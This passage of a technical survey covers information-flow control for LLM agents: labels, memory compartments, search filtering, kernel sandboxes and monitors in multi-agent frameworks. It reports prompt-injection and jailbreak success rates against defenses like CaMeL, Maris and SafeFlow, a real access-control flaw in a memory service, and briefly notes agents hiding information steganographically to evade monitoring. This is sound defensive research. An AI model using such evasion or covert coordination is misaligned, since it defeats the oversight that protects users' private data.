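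| CaMeL without policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL with policy checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 |

Randori's label rules were on throughout, but it enforced only some of CaMeL's policies, and its programs could endorse untrusted data, that is, treat it as trusted for a stated purpose. Without endorsement, it completed 26 of 48 tasks on MiMo-v2.5. This is still more than CaMeL completed with its checks on, but the gap is smaller and the margins of error are wide. Label checks can still reduce task completion when the whole plan is fixed in advance. In Girrens and Wang's SPA, which plans this way, the checks cut completed AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%.

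Across three models, attacks on Randori succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or a file that the user's task would never involve, so a plan written before the agent read any untrusted data was enough to stop the attack. The remaining combinations account for 423 runs, including both successes. Both successes came from the same case, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori had endorsed the file, and no label could have distinguished the attacker's payment from the genuine one. Without the endorsement, Randori would have blocked the genuine payment too.

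Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks, using newer models. The numbers of tasks completed without an attack were:

| Model | ELBA, checks on | CaMeL, checks on | ELBA, checks off | CaMeL, checks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With so few tasks, a difference of three could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues also ran each model on 105 combinations of task and attack, and with the checks on, ELBA's lead was clear for all four models. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls a model again whenever it has to respond to new data.

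Both systems resisted all of the benchmark's attacks even with their checks off, so these attacks are now a weak test of the checks. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case, in which any subagent that read planted text received the attacker's instructions instead of its task. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without checks, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. This is better evidence for a shared workplace than the standard attacks, because the checks held even when the subagent was working for the attacker. But the attacker still had to plant text, and nobody simulated a colleague who asks for private data directly.

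### Planning with the policy in view

In these designs, the planning model usually isn't given the rules that will block it. It may open a variable it doesn't need and then be unable to send anything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026) presents Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model this information. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the planning model tracks its own context label. Before opening a variable, it has to explain why it needs the content and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

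Kolluri and colleagues also changed how they measured success. Real products often ask a person to approve risky actions, so they counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with no approvals at all. The results for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
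| Labels only | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

On this measure, labels let the agent do more by itself, whereas comparisons with an unprotected agent show only their drawbacks. With approvals allowed, Prudentia on o4-mini completed 73.2% of the tasks and needed 19.2 approvals on average across the whole benchmark. FIDES completed 75.7% but needed 36.8 approvals. These counts are based on the assumption that people approve every harmless request.

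Part of the saving comes from asking Alex to endorse data once instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, Prudentia can ask him one question instead of ten. Kolluri and colleagues considered doing the same for confidentiality, so that Alex could lift the restrictions on a whole document with one answer, but decided against it. They argue that a person should approve each disclosure separately because whether it is right to release private information depends heavily on the situation.

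## Compartments in shared memory, search indexes and files

Isolation controls what a model reads during a task. Agents also save what they learn in memories, search indexes and files, where other people's agents may find it weeks later. In the examples so far, Alex, Priya and Marco could all read everything in their agents' shared memory. Suppose their employer now gives each note its own set of readers. Alex's agent reads in Priya's preview that sales are down 12% and saves the figure as a note. The platform has to label the note correctly and enforce that label whenever an agent searches for, summarises, updates or deletes the note.

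### Writing and labelling a note

The safest label for a new note is the agent's context label at the time of writing, here {Alex, Priya}. Some memory services instead have a model choose a label from the content. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft design in which a model splits each message into facts and marks each one as private to its user or public. The model's instructions treat organisational announcements as public, and personal preferences and financial data as private. A note that sales are down 12% could count as either an organisational announcement or financial data.

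Johnson and colleagues tested five models on 672 simulated messages from 93 users. The best one chose the expected label 96.0% of the time. Ordinary code then enforces the labels, so a search never considers notes labeled private to another user. But the code enforces wrong labels too, and even the best model mislabeled 4% of the messages.

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes MIXUA, a system that relies less on the model that writes the notes. It splits the record of a finished task into a reusable part and a protected part, and gives each to a separate writer. Notes from the protected part can go only into their owner's memory, whatever the writer suggests. To test this, Wang and colleagues planted private facts, such as a half-filled loan application, in the agents' working folders. At most 0.02% of checks found a planted fact where another user could read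 it. Users' preferences about document style leaked more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. The method still depends on splitting the record correctly.

Neither system can express the label {Alex, Priya}, because a note's readers are either one user or everyone. If the sales figure is private to Alex, Priya's agent can't find it, and if it is public, Marco's agent can. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not support secrets shared within one team.

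Saving a note can reveal what other notes contain. Many services reject a new note if the memory already contains a similar one. If this check covers notes that Marco may not read, he can check for one about falling sales by trying to save "sales are down 12%" and seeing whether the service rejects it as a duplicate. AIM avoids this by comparing a private note only with the same user's other private notes.

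### Searching the index

A memory service makes notes searchable by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The embedding is derived from the note, so it needs the note's label. A search converts the query in the same way and returns the notes with the closest embeddings. This ranking ignores permissions, so if Marco asks how sales are going, Priya's figure is probably the best match.

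Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, state the missing requirement as an invariant, a condition that must always hold. With reader sets, it says that for every requester u, query q and access path p,

x ∈ resultₚ(u, q) ⟹ u ∈ readers(x).

An access path is any way of retrieving stored items, such as a search, a lookup by identifier, a list of recent notes or an export. One path without the check is enough to cause a leak.

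The invariant covers who receives a note, but not where the note goes next. If Marco asks Alex's agent a question, the agent may search with Alex's rights and correctly receive a note containing Priya's figure. The search must therefore return the note with its label, so that the check at the sink can block the reply to Marco.

A service can remove forbidden notes before or after it ranks them. Suppose a search returns the three closest notes, and the whole store ranks as follows for Marco's question:

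| Rank | Note | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya's sales figure | Alex, Priya |
| 2 | Alex's forecast | Alex |
| 3 | Dates for sales training | Alex, Priya, Marco |
| 4 | Marco's email about sales | Alex, Marco |
| 5 | Sales team contacts | Alex, Priya, Marco |

If the service filters after ranking, it takes the top three notes, removes two and gives Marco only the training dates. If it filters first, he gets the notes ranked 3, 4 and 5. Both methods satisfy the invariant, but filtering after ranking violates non-interference. Without Priya's note, the notes below it would each move up a place and Marco would get two results instead of one. He could reword his search and use the number of missing results to infer what the hidden notes are about.

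Filtering first prevents this if the ranking also ignores hidden notes. Keyword search rankings often include them, because they give more weight to rare words and measure rarity across the whole store.

Filtering afterwards also works badly in a large store. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how many of the right passages appeared in the top five results when the service fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then filtered them:

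| Passages in the store | Share of the right passages found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

A tenant is a customer or department that shares the system with others but should see only its own data. As the store grew, other tenants' passages filled the list of search results before the filter ran. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can apply the filter during the search.

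They also tested how much a shared index leaks with and without a permission check. Three simulated tenants (finance, engineering and legal) each had 100 documents in the index, and users made 300 requests for other departments' material. Without the check, 98% to 100% of the requests returned at least one forbidden passage, as expected, since the search wasn't restricted by department. With the check, none did. The check also stopped all 90 prompt injections, such as queries in which users pretended to be someone with more rights, because it filters by the user's login, regardless of the query's text. It added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer.

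This result assumes that the login system identifies the right tenant, that nobody changes a document's owner after it enters the index, and that the database applies its filters correctly. Arceo and Narsing also found no leaks when the user's own application requested the filtered search. But a compromised application could skip the filter, so they recommend enforcing it on the server.

### A live test of a memory service

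Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw, a memory service that companies already use. Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, which develops it. MemClaw divides each customer's agents into fleets, and a note can be open to all of the customer's agents, one fleet or a single agent.

The researchers set up four fleets of six agents within one tenant. In each fleet, one agent saved two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself. Each of the 24 agents then tried to obtain all eight secrets, for 192 attempts in total. The scopes allowed 28 attempts and ruled out the other 164, of which 144 came from agents in other fleets and 20 from agents in the same fleet trying to get another agent's personal secret.

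All these attempts used a tenant-wide key, which is designed to read everything the customer has stored and doesn't identify an agent. Looking up a secret by its identifier succeeded in all 164 out-of-scope attempts, but this is not a breach in itself, because the key had the right to read the notes. Searches returned the secret in 72 of the 164 attempts (43.9%), even though each search named the asking agent's fleet as a filter. That suggests the filter was unreliable, but it doesn't show what an agent with its own key could read.

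A separate, smaller test did find a breach. The researchers gave an agent its own key with trust level 1, and the agent retrieved another fleet's note, which should require level 2. MemClaw had identified the agent correctly, but the lookup code checked only the tenant, not the fleet, the note's scope or the trust level. If the employer in the running example had used a service with this flaw, Marco's agent could have read Priya's figure after finding the note's identifier in a log.

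The company fixed the lookup code the next day. In a retest with agents' own keys, none of 36 lookups from other fleets succeeded at level 1, and all 36 succeeded at level 2. MemClaw now answers a forbidden lookup with "not found", so the agent can't tell whether the note exists. Margalit and colleagues write that lookups now use the filter that searches already had. The retest covered only lookups, so it doesn't show how well that filter works in a search with an agent's own key.

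### What a clean test proves

In another test of MemClaw, agents from outside a fleet made 80 searches for its notes and found none. If each search leaks independently with probability p, the chance of 80 clean results is (1 − p)⁸⁰. This is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%.

So with 95% confidence, the test rules out only leak rates above about 3.7%. Margalit and colleagues give an upper limit of 4.6%, because they use a two-sided interval. For n clean probes, the one-sided limit is roughly 3/n:

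| Clean probes | Leak rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 36 (MemClaw's repaired lookup) | 8.0% |
| 80 (MemClaw searches from outside the fleet) | 3.7% |
| 300 (Arceo and Narsing's permission check) | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a rate of 3.7%, a workplace that made a thousand such searches a day would have 37 leaks a day.

The calculation also assumes that the probes are independent. The 80 searches covered only 40 notes, with two searches for each. If both searches for a note always succeed or fail together, there are effectively 40 trials, and the limit rises to 7.2%. The probes must also resemble what an attacker would do. These were ordinary searches, and in the earlier test the same search service had returned 72 out-of-scope notes.

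The agent-key test exposed the faulty lookup with a single forbidden request, and reading the code showed the cause. More searches would never have found it, because the lookup was on a different access path. When code enforces a rule, it is more useful to check that every path calls the rule than to repeat one probe thousands of times.

### Summaries, updates and deletions

Suppose Alex's agent combines Priya's figure with Marco's email, saves the summary "Marco wants new monitors, but sales are down", and mistakenly marks it as readable by all three colleagues. When Marco finds the summary, the retrieval invariant holds because he is one of its listed readers, but he learns what was in Priya's preview. The platform therefore also needs a rule for writing that makes a saved summary keep the context label under which the model wrote it, here {Alex}.

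Recomputing that label when someone's access changes requires a list of the summary's sources. In Margalit and colleagues' tests, MemClaw correctly traced all 50 chains of four notes back to their origins. But the test software had recorded each link itself. An agent that fails to record a source would break the chain, so the platform should record what the agent reads.

Updates can also leak information. Suppose the memory contains a note, readable by everyone, that says the quarter is on track. After reading the preview, Alex's agent saves a correction that only Alex and Priya may read. MemClaw marks the older of two contradictory notes as outdated, so searches for active notes omit it. If a platform does this across compartments, Marco can't read the correction, but he can see that the old note has disappeared.

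Some databases for classified information avoid this by keeping both versions, a technique called polyinstantiation. Alex and Priya see the correction, while Marco still sees the old note. But until someone with the right to release the correction does so, Marco may make plans based on a statement his colleagues know is false.

If Priya asks for her figure to be forgotten, it may remain in the note's embedding, any summaries and copies in files even after the note is deleted. The recorded sources show which items to delete or regenerate.

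*GATEMEM* (2026) is a benchmark that tests usefulness, access control and forgetting together. It contains 91 simulated stories in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 questions from people who have different rights. The results for the office stories with GPT-5.4 were:

| Method | Legitimate questions answered | Access failures | Forgetting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
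| Ordinary search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Search that uses the access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| Mem0, a dedicated memory system | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

No method did well on all three measures with any of the six models tested. The best combined result came from GPT-5.4 on the medical stories, with the whole history in its context. It answered 91.4% of legitimate questions but mishandled 10.4% of the requests it should have refused or answered only in part.

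The actual leak rate is somewhat lower than these failure rates, because an access failure includes any case where the agent answered as if the request were allowed, even if it revealed nothing protected. The task is also harder than filtering by a fixed list of readers, because people in the stories change permissions in ordinary conversation. A platform with strict labels would have to turn those remarks into label changes before its code could enforce the new permissions.

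*GATEMEM* tests deletion only through the agent's answers, so a system can pass while the deleted text is still in its database. It also accepts the reply "The requested information has been deleted", which confirms that there was something to delete.

### Labels beneath the agent

An agent that can run shell commands can bypass the memory service. It might copy Priya's preview into a file that another program later uploads. An operating system can prevent this by labelling files and processes (running programs). A process's label gets stricter as the process reads data, much as an agent's context label does.

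Asbestos (2005) and HiStar (2006) were research operating systems with such labels built in, and Flume (2007) brought them to Linux. Hails (2012) applied the idea to websites that run apps by outside developers. An app could work with users' private data, but the platform stopped it from sending that data to anyone the data's policies didn't allow. Agents pose a similar problem because they need private data but nobody can fully trust them with it.

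FLOWSH, Kim and colleagues' shell for agents, applies such labels to each command:

1. The command runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and starts with the agent's context label.
2. A monitor in the Linux kernel records which files the command opens, and a proxy records its network connections. The command's label becomes the join of its starting label and the labels of all these inputs.
3. The proxy checks each network request before sending it. Changes to files stay in a temporary layer until the command ends and the shell has checked them.
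4. The shell stores the final label with every file the command changed, so the label is still there in later sessions.

Suppose Alex's agent runs `grep sales preview.txt > notes.txt`, which copies the lines containing "sales" into a new file. The model never sees those lines, but `notes.txt` still gets the label {Alex, Priya}. If the agent tries to upload the file a week later in a new conversation, the proxy can compare that label with the destination's readers.

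Kim and colleagues explain that Flume would not let a process read a confidential file while the process had a public network connection open, even if the process never used that connection. FLOWSH waits until a command tries to send something, so it blocks harmless work less often.

Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office and programming tasks, each run three times, FLOWSH needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for the sandbox, and completed 88% of the runs, compared with 96%. In another test, nobody could approve actions, and the researchers let the attacker control the model's output as soon as the model had read planted text. FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks but completed only 59% of the ordinary runs.

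The policy in these tests, like Microsoft's example policy for Teams, lets private data go anywhere if all the inputs are trusted, so it doesn't catch honest mistakes. An employer can remove this exception, although Kim and colleagues expect this would require more approvals. FLOWSH also labels whole files, doesn't support programs that keep running after a command ends, and trusts everything outside the sandbox.

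*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) enforces a simpler rule in the Linux kernel. Before a task starts, a person marks each listed file as allowed, denied or "no egress". A process that reads a no-egress file loses network access, even over connections it opened earlier. The restriction spreads to files the process writes and to programs that receive its output through a pipe or local socket.

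This confines data to the machine rather than to a compartment. Once Alex's agent has read Priya's preview, it can't send the figures over the network, even to Priya, because ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations. If the harness reads the restricted output, it might also lose its connection to a remotely hosted model.

All 19 security tests passed each of the 30 times they were run (570 runs in total), which shows that those 19 protections work consistently. Cui and colleagues exclude from their scope unlisted files, implicit flows, some ways for programs to communicate, and attackers who control the kernel. On workloads that constantly opened and read files, the checks added about 12% to 13% to the running time on a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical one.

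*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) puts the checks in a runtime, a layer of software between agents and their tools. The runtime records the sources and labels of all data it delivers. Before data leaves, the runtime checks whether the destination has clearance for those labels. The platform's operator defines the destinations, so the model can't relabel Marco's address as Priya's. For some sensitive data, a person can instead approve one message to one destination. The approval works once, applies only to the exact content and source versions approved, and doesn't change the label of the original. If Priya revised her preview after Alex approved a message to Marco, the approval would no longer apply.

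Agents in this runtime can write new tools and start other agents, but neither gives them more rights over existing data. A message to another agent keeps its labels. In the main evaluation, Zhang found no unauthorised effects in 119 cases, which by the earlier calculation is compatible with a rate of up to 2.5%.

The runtime controls only what passes through it. Zhang doesn't claim that it isolates programs as well as a kernel or a verified sandbox would. Some tool servers run as ordinary programs under the operator's account, so a malicious one could read files without going through the runtime. Kernel-level checks could limit that damage. Neither runtime nor kernel checks can stop Priya from forwarding a message she was allowed to receive.

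### Model weights as a shared store

A company can also train a model on its own documents. The model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, are then derived from all of those documents, so by the join rule only people who may read every document may use the model. Filtering a search doesn't help. Arceo and Narsing note that their design controls what enters the context, not what the model learned in training, and that a separate model for each tenant would be costly.

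Tiwari and colleagues proposed a design that needs less compute in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2024). They train a separate module for each security domain (a set of documents with the same access rules) and run only the modules the current user may access. If the finance documents affect only the finance module, and that module never runs for Marco, the model answers him as if it had never trained on them. This is non-interference for training data, and it requires that the layers all users share and the component that chooses between modules learn nothing from private documents.

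FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses a similar structure so that organisations can contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation trains its own module, and whoever runs the combined model can leave any module out. A workplace could enforce reader sets in the same way, provided that the server, not the user, chooses which modules to include.

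Text that the model writes with the finance module switched on still needs the finance label. If an agent saves that text in memory that everyone can read, or someone uses it to train a shared module, the separation is lost. Modules suit large, stable collections better than individual documents. A preview that only Alex and Priya may read would need its own module, and keeping it as a labelled note takes far fewer resources.

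## How labels and leaks spread across several agents

Alex's agent and Priya's agent can leak private data to Marco once they message each other, even if a company tested each agent separately and correctly found that it didn't reveal private data to him.

### Secure agents that leak when connected

The problem predates language models, and McCullough (1988) studied it for ordinary computer systems in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. It arises for non-deterministic systems, which, like most agents, can respond to the same input in more than one way.

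Suppose the two agents can exchange private messages, and each tosses a coin every morning. If its coin lands heads, an agent sends the other agent one private message. Priya may also send Alex's agent one private email, and Marco must not find out whether she did. In the evening, Marco asks each agent whether it handled an odd or an even number of private messages that day. The table shows the answers of Alex's agent and Priya's agent, in that order.

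| Coin tosses | Priya did not write | Priya wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Both tails | Even, even | Odd, even |
| One head | Odd, odd | Even, odd |
| Both heads | Even, even | Odd, even |

Alex's and Priya's agents are each safe alone. Whatever private messages come in, each agent's own toss makes "odd" and "even" equally likely, so Marco learns nothing from either answer by itself. But both counts include the same tosses, so Marco can cancel them out by comparing the answers. If the answers differ, Marco knows that Priya wrote.

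The leak needs messages in both directions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives composition when there is no feedback, meaning that nothing an agent sends can come back to affect it. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explained which definitions survive feedback too. He treated each definition as a rule for splicing two possible runs into a third, which must also be possible:

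- Generalised non-interference takes the private inputs from one run and everything public from the other. The private outputs may be anything that makes the result a possible run.
- Separability takes the private inputs *and* private outputs from one run and everything public from the other.

Alex's agent satisfies the weaker rule, generalised non-interference, because an extra private message can always make the count fit the answer. It fails separability because a run with two private messages can't contain the answer "odd". McLean proved that both properties still hold when systems that have them are run side by side or pass messages one way. With feedback, separability still holds, but generalised non-interference may not.

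Separability is too strict for most workplaces because it doesn't let public events affect private ones. Alex's agent could not privately pass Marco's question on to Priya. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposed restrictiveness, a property that also still holds when systems are connected. Roughly, it has to hold at every moment, so a private message that arrives just before Marco's question must not affect the answer. Alex's agent fails this test because its toss is over by evening and one more message would flip its answer. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) showed that a still weaker property can be enough.

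Updates can break security as well. McLean found that a system can lose these properties through refinement, in which developers narrow down what the system may do. If an update removes the coin toss from Alex's agent, the agent does nothing it couldn't do before, but its answer now depends directly on how many private messages it received. Setting a model's temperature to zero is also a refinement, because it removes most of the model's randomness.

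An agent can also leak a secret by going silent. Many practical tools allow a secret to affect whether a program keeps going, as long as it affects nothing else. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, showed that two programs that each meet this condition can violate it when they run in parallel. The tools they list as enforcing it include a sequential version of LIO, the Haskell library that ELBA builds on. Suppose Alex's agent gets stuck if sales are down and otherwise posts "ready". Priya's agent, which uses only public information, posts "carrying on without Alex" if it has seen no "ready" after an hour. The condition allows Alex's agent to go silent, but Priya's agent turns that silence into a public sign that sales are down.

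### What a platform of agents has to guarantee

Label tracking would have stopped the coin-tossing agents. Each count depends on private messages, so both answers get a label that excludes Marco, and the check at the channel blocks them. For one agent alone this is overcautious, but for the connected pair it is correct. A platform can therefore avoid proving a composable property for each agent separately, provided its labels cover everything that passes between agents. That requires at least the following:

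- Every message carries a label, and the recipient's context label rises before its model reads the message.
- The label covers the decision to send the message as well as its text, because a stock phrase can reveal why an agent sent it.
- Agents share nothing outside labelled messages and stores, not even a memory kept by the model's provider.
- A timeout gets the label of the task that timed out, so no agent can publicly report another's private silence.

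LLMbda's non-interference theorem covers a program with many conversations, so its guarantee applies to agents written as parts of one such program. The guarantee extends to agents that run as separate programs only if somebody proves that the connection between them meets similar conditions.

A simpler option is to leave out connections. Mantel notes that a system satisfies most information-flow properties if the parts that handle secrets have no connection to the parts that outsiders see. An employer could let the agents that work on unreleased figures exchange messages with each other but not with any agent in the team channel. This makes a leak through messages impossible, but the agents in the channel can't do any work that needs the figures.

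### Monitors inside the conversation framework

Developers usually build multi-agent systems with a framework that passes messages between the agents. Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard-by-Development*, put reference monitors into two popular ones, AutoGen and LangGraph. Their system, Maris, checks messages between two agents, messages to a whole group, and messages between an agent and its model, tools or users. The developer writes a list of rules, and a verification tool checks the list for contradictions. For the running example, a simplified rule might be:

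```
source:        alex_agent
destination:   marco_agent
disallow_data: ["sales figures"]
action:        block
```

When a message matches a rule's source and destination, a separate language model without tools checks the message for the forbidden data. Maris then blocks the message, masks the data or issues a warning.

The tests covered three systems, with one participant acting as the attacker. The attacker either only recorded the messages it received or also injected instructions asking for more data. An attack succeeded if at least one sensitive item reached the attacker.

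| System | Attacks that succeeded without Maris | With Maris | Added delay per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outreach | 90–96% | 0% | 41 seconds |
| Supply-chain advice | 81% | 0% | 2.5 seconds |
| Travel booking | 95–100% | 0% | 81 seconds |

The paper's text gives 88% instead of 81% for the supply-chain system without Maris. With Maris on, the agents still completed at least 95% of their tasks. Adding it meant changing at most 15 lines of code per system, plus writing the rules.

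Much of the leakage came from how the framework shares messages. In AutoGen's group chats, every agent receives every message so that the framework can decide who speaks next. The hospital's planning agent therefore received patient records without requesting them. In the supply-chain system, messages follow fixed routes and the agent that checks code never receives the supplier database, so Cui and colleagues didn't test eavesdropping there. Using fixed routes instead of a group chat prevents some leaks that a monitor would otherwise have to catch.

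The zero-leak results are also weaker evidence than they appear. The hospital tests used 50 queries. By the previous section's calculation for clean tests, finding no leaks in 50 independent trials is compatible with a leak rate of up to 5.8%. The injections also tried to make agents hand over data, but did not try to disguise it from the detector.

Maris also checks each message's content and doesn't carry a label over to the next one. If Alex's agent may tell Priya's agent about sales and Priya's agent may write to Marco's, the developer has to remember to write a rule for the second route too. A note such as "hold off on hiring" might get through on either route.

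### Following a request through the workflow

A harmful request can look harmless at each step. One agent reads the preview, a second rewrites it as a "market note", and a third emails the note to an outsider. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, look for such chains with a taint graph, where a taint is a label that marks risky data or a risky action. The graph's nodes are tasks, messages, tool calls and agents, and its edges show which node passed something to which. SafeFlow works as follows:

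1. A language model, helped by keyword rules, reads the user's request and assigns taints from a fixed list of seven, such as "sensitive read" and "external send".
2. The planner divides the request among agents, and ordinary code copies the taints along the edges.
3. A language model reconstructs what each node does with the data, using the messages and tool calls that led to it.
4. Code holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until it can examine the whole graph.
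5. If a path leads from a protected source to a forbidden sink, the code discards the action and reports the path. Otherwise it releases the action only if the task needs it and the target is an authorised one.

The researchers tested 440 harmful workflows, 110 from each of four benchmarks. Without a defence, 69.3% of them succeeded. SafeFlow reduced this to 12.7%, and GuardAgent, the best of three other defences, reduced it to 27.5%. Agents completed 89% to 92% of harmless tasks with SafeFlow, depending on the benchmark, and 94% to 97% without a defence. SafeFlow added an average of 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow.

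Carrying taints between agents explains much of the low success rate of attacks. When the researchers let only three of the seven taints pass between agents, the rate rose to 22.8%. It rose about as much, to 25.4%, when the model reconstructing a step could see only that step.

Attackers who know about SafeFlow can succeed more often. Three attacks designed to hide the evidence succeeded 22.7% of the time on average. One general jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, raised the rate to 32.3%. SafeFlow's rules are fixed code, but models supply some of the facts that the rules check. If the first model fails to detect that a file is sensitive, the code may have no protected source to trace a path from. FIDES, Microsoft's design, avoids this weakness by taking labels from the tools that fetch the data.

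SafeFlow's taints mark data as sensitive without recording who may read it. To let an agent email the preview to Priya but not to Marco, the platform therefore needs separate records of which recipients each task authorises. The benchmarks cover prompt injection, unsafe tool use, risky code and harmful web browsing, so the 12.7% doesn't measure how often an agent would give one colleague's data to another.

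### When only the messages are visible

SafeFlow needs a record of what each agent read and why it acted, but an employer that buys a finished agent may see only its incoming and outgoing messages. Mantel similarly observed in 2002 that vendors of software components are often unwilling to reveal details of their products.

Dai and colleagues explain that if the log doesn't link reading a secret to sending a message, their checker treats the two as unrelated, acceptable events. As a fallback, the checker holds back any visible high-impact action whose origin is unclear. This doesn't stop actions that bypass the log.

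For a closed agent, the context label has to cover everything the agent has ever received. Starting a new conversation doesn't reset this label, because the product may keep a memory that the employer can't inspect. If Priya's agent is closed and has received both her preview and an email from Marco to Alex and Priya, all its later output gets the label {Alex, Priya}, even when it only reports a meeting time.

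The employer can instead use secure multi-execution, which runs a separate copy of the product for each audience. The employer doesn't need to see the product's internals for this, but the vendor must keep the copies apart, and the employer may have only the vendor's assurance that it does.

A content filter like Maris can still inspect a closed agent's messages, but it can only detect content it recognises. Reid and colleagues list steganographic coordination, where agents hide information in ordinary-looking messages, as one way a group of agents could evade monitoring.

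### Label creep across a network

Label creep builds up within an agent as it reads, and spreads between agents through messages. How far it spreads depends on which agents send messages to which. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures this in a simulation that uses no language model. The simulation represents agents as linked points in a graph, and a task as a second graph that shows which tool calls need the results of which others.

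The simulation has two labels, low and high. Some tool calls introduce a high label. An agent's label becomes high when it makes such a call, or when it receives or forwards high data, and it stays high. The utility loss is

L = (tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one) / (all tool calls).

Some loss is unavoidable because the task requires sensitive data. Gregory and colleagues therefore also calculated the loss for an ideal network, with a direct link wherever one agent needs another's result. The excess loss is the actual network's loss minus the ideal network's loss.

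Excess loss can arise when unrelated messages pass through the same agent. Suppose Priya's agent reads the preview and Alex's agent summarises it, while an office agent finds a free room and Marco's agent books it. With direct links, two of the four calls have a high label, so L is 50%. If every message instead goes through a coordinating agent that forwards the preview first, the coordinator's label becomes high, and it passes that label to Marco's agent along with the room number. Three of the four calls are then high, and the excess loss is 25 percentage points. There would be no excess if the room booking came first.

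The main experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each and sampled many possible orders of execution. The table shows the approximate excess loss with five working agents and four sensitive calls. The link counts follow from how the researchers define each layout.

| Layout | Excess loss | Links with 5 agents | Links with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh: every agent linked to every other | 0 points | 10 | 190 |
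| Ring: each agent linked to two neighbours | 3 points | 5 | 20 |
| Hierarchy: a supervisor and two managers | 4 points | 7 | 22 |
| Star: one coordinator in the middle | 5 points | 5 | 20 |

Density, the share of possible links that exist, had a rank correlation of −0.96 with utility loss, meaning that denser layouts almost always had a lower loss. The correlation is based on only nine layouts, but the cause is clear, since other agents don't have to forward sensitive data when there are direct links.

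More links also mean more routes to monitor. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so the number grows with the square of n. Gregory and colleagues suggest a sparser random network as a compromise, because including each possible link with probability 0.3 gives 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. But the five-agent network they tested happened to have 70% of all possible links, so its good result is weak evidence about how a sparse network would perform.

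Adding agents reduced the total loss, because the same 20 calls were spread over more separate contexts. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the total loss further in every layout. An employer could, for example, give all the finance tools to one agent and keep them away from the agents that talk to everyone. Concentration increased the *excess* loss in layouts without direct links, but only because it reduced the ideal network's loss even more.

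These results may not carry over fully to real agents. A high label doesn't always block a call, so L measures exposure to restrictions rather than failed tasks. The simulation also assumes that a coordinator takes on the label of everything it forwards. That is right for a language model that reads each message, but a coordinator could keep its own label low by forwarding sealed values, as ELBA's main agent does. A star might then do as well as a mesh while using far fewer links.

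In another respect, the model underestimates label creep because it treats all sensitive data alike. Once an agent's label is high, a second secret adds no further restrictions. With reader sets, each additional secret can shrink the set of people the agent may write to, as the two emails to Alex did.

Even the ideal network lost many calls because of high labels. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a good layout can reduce the loss but not remove it, and that some labels will have to be relaxed deliberately.

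### Harmless answers that add up to a secret

Labels can be correct on every item and still miss a secret that follows from several of them. Suppose a policy that everyone may read sets the sales team's bonuses at 1% of quarterly sales, and a budget that everyone may read puts the bonuses at £40,000. Marco's agent gets the policy from Alex's agent and the budget from Priya's, and works out that sales were £4 million. The label of the result is

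{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Priya, Marco} = {Alex, Priya, Marco},

although only Alex and Priya may read the sales figure itself. The join keeps the restrictions of its inputs, but it can't add one that none of them had.

This would violate strict non-interference, because the budget depends on sales. But whoever made the budget public had in effect released the sales figure before label tracking began.

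One remedy is a rule about combinations. Let R be the set of items Marco has already received and F a set that he may not have in full. The platform refuses him a new item x if

F ⊆ R ∪ {x}.

The rule works only if somebody has thought of every F in advance and the record of R covers every agent Marco can ask. It also fails if he already knows the policy from elsewhere or asks a colleague to request the budget.

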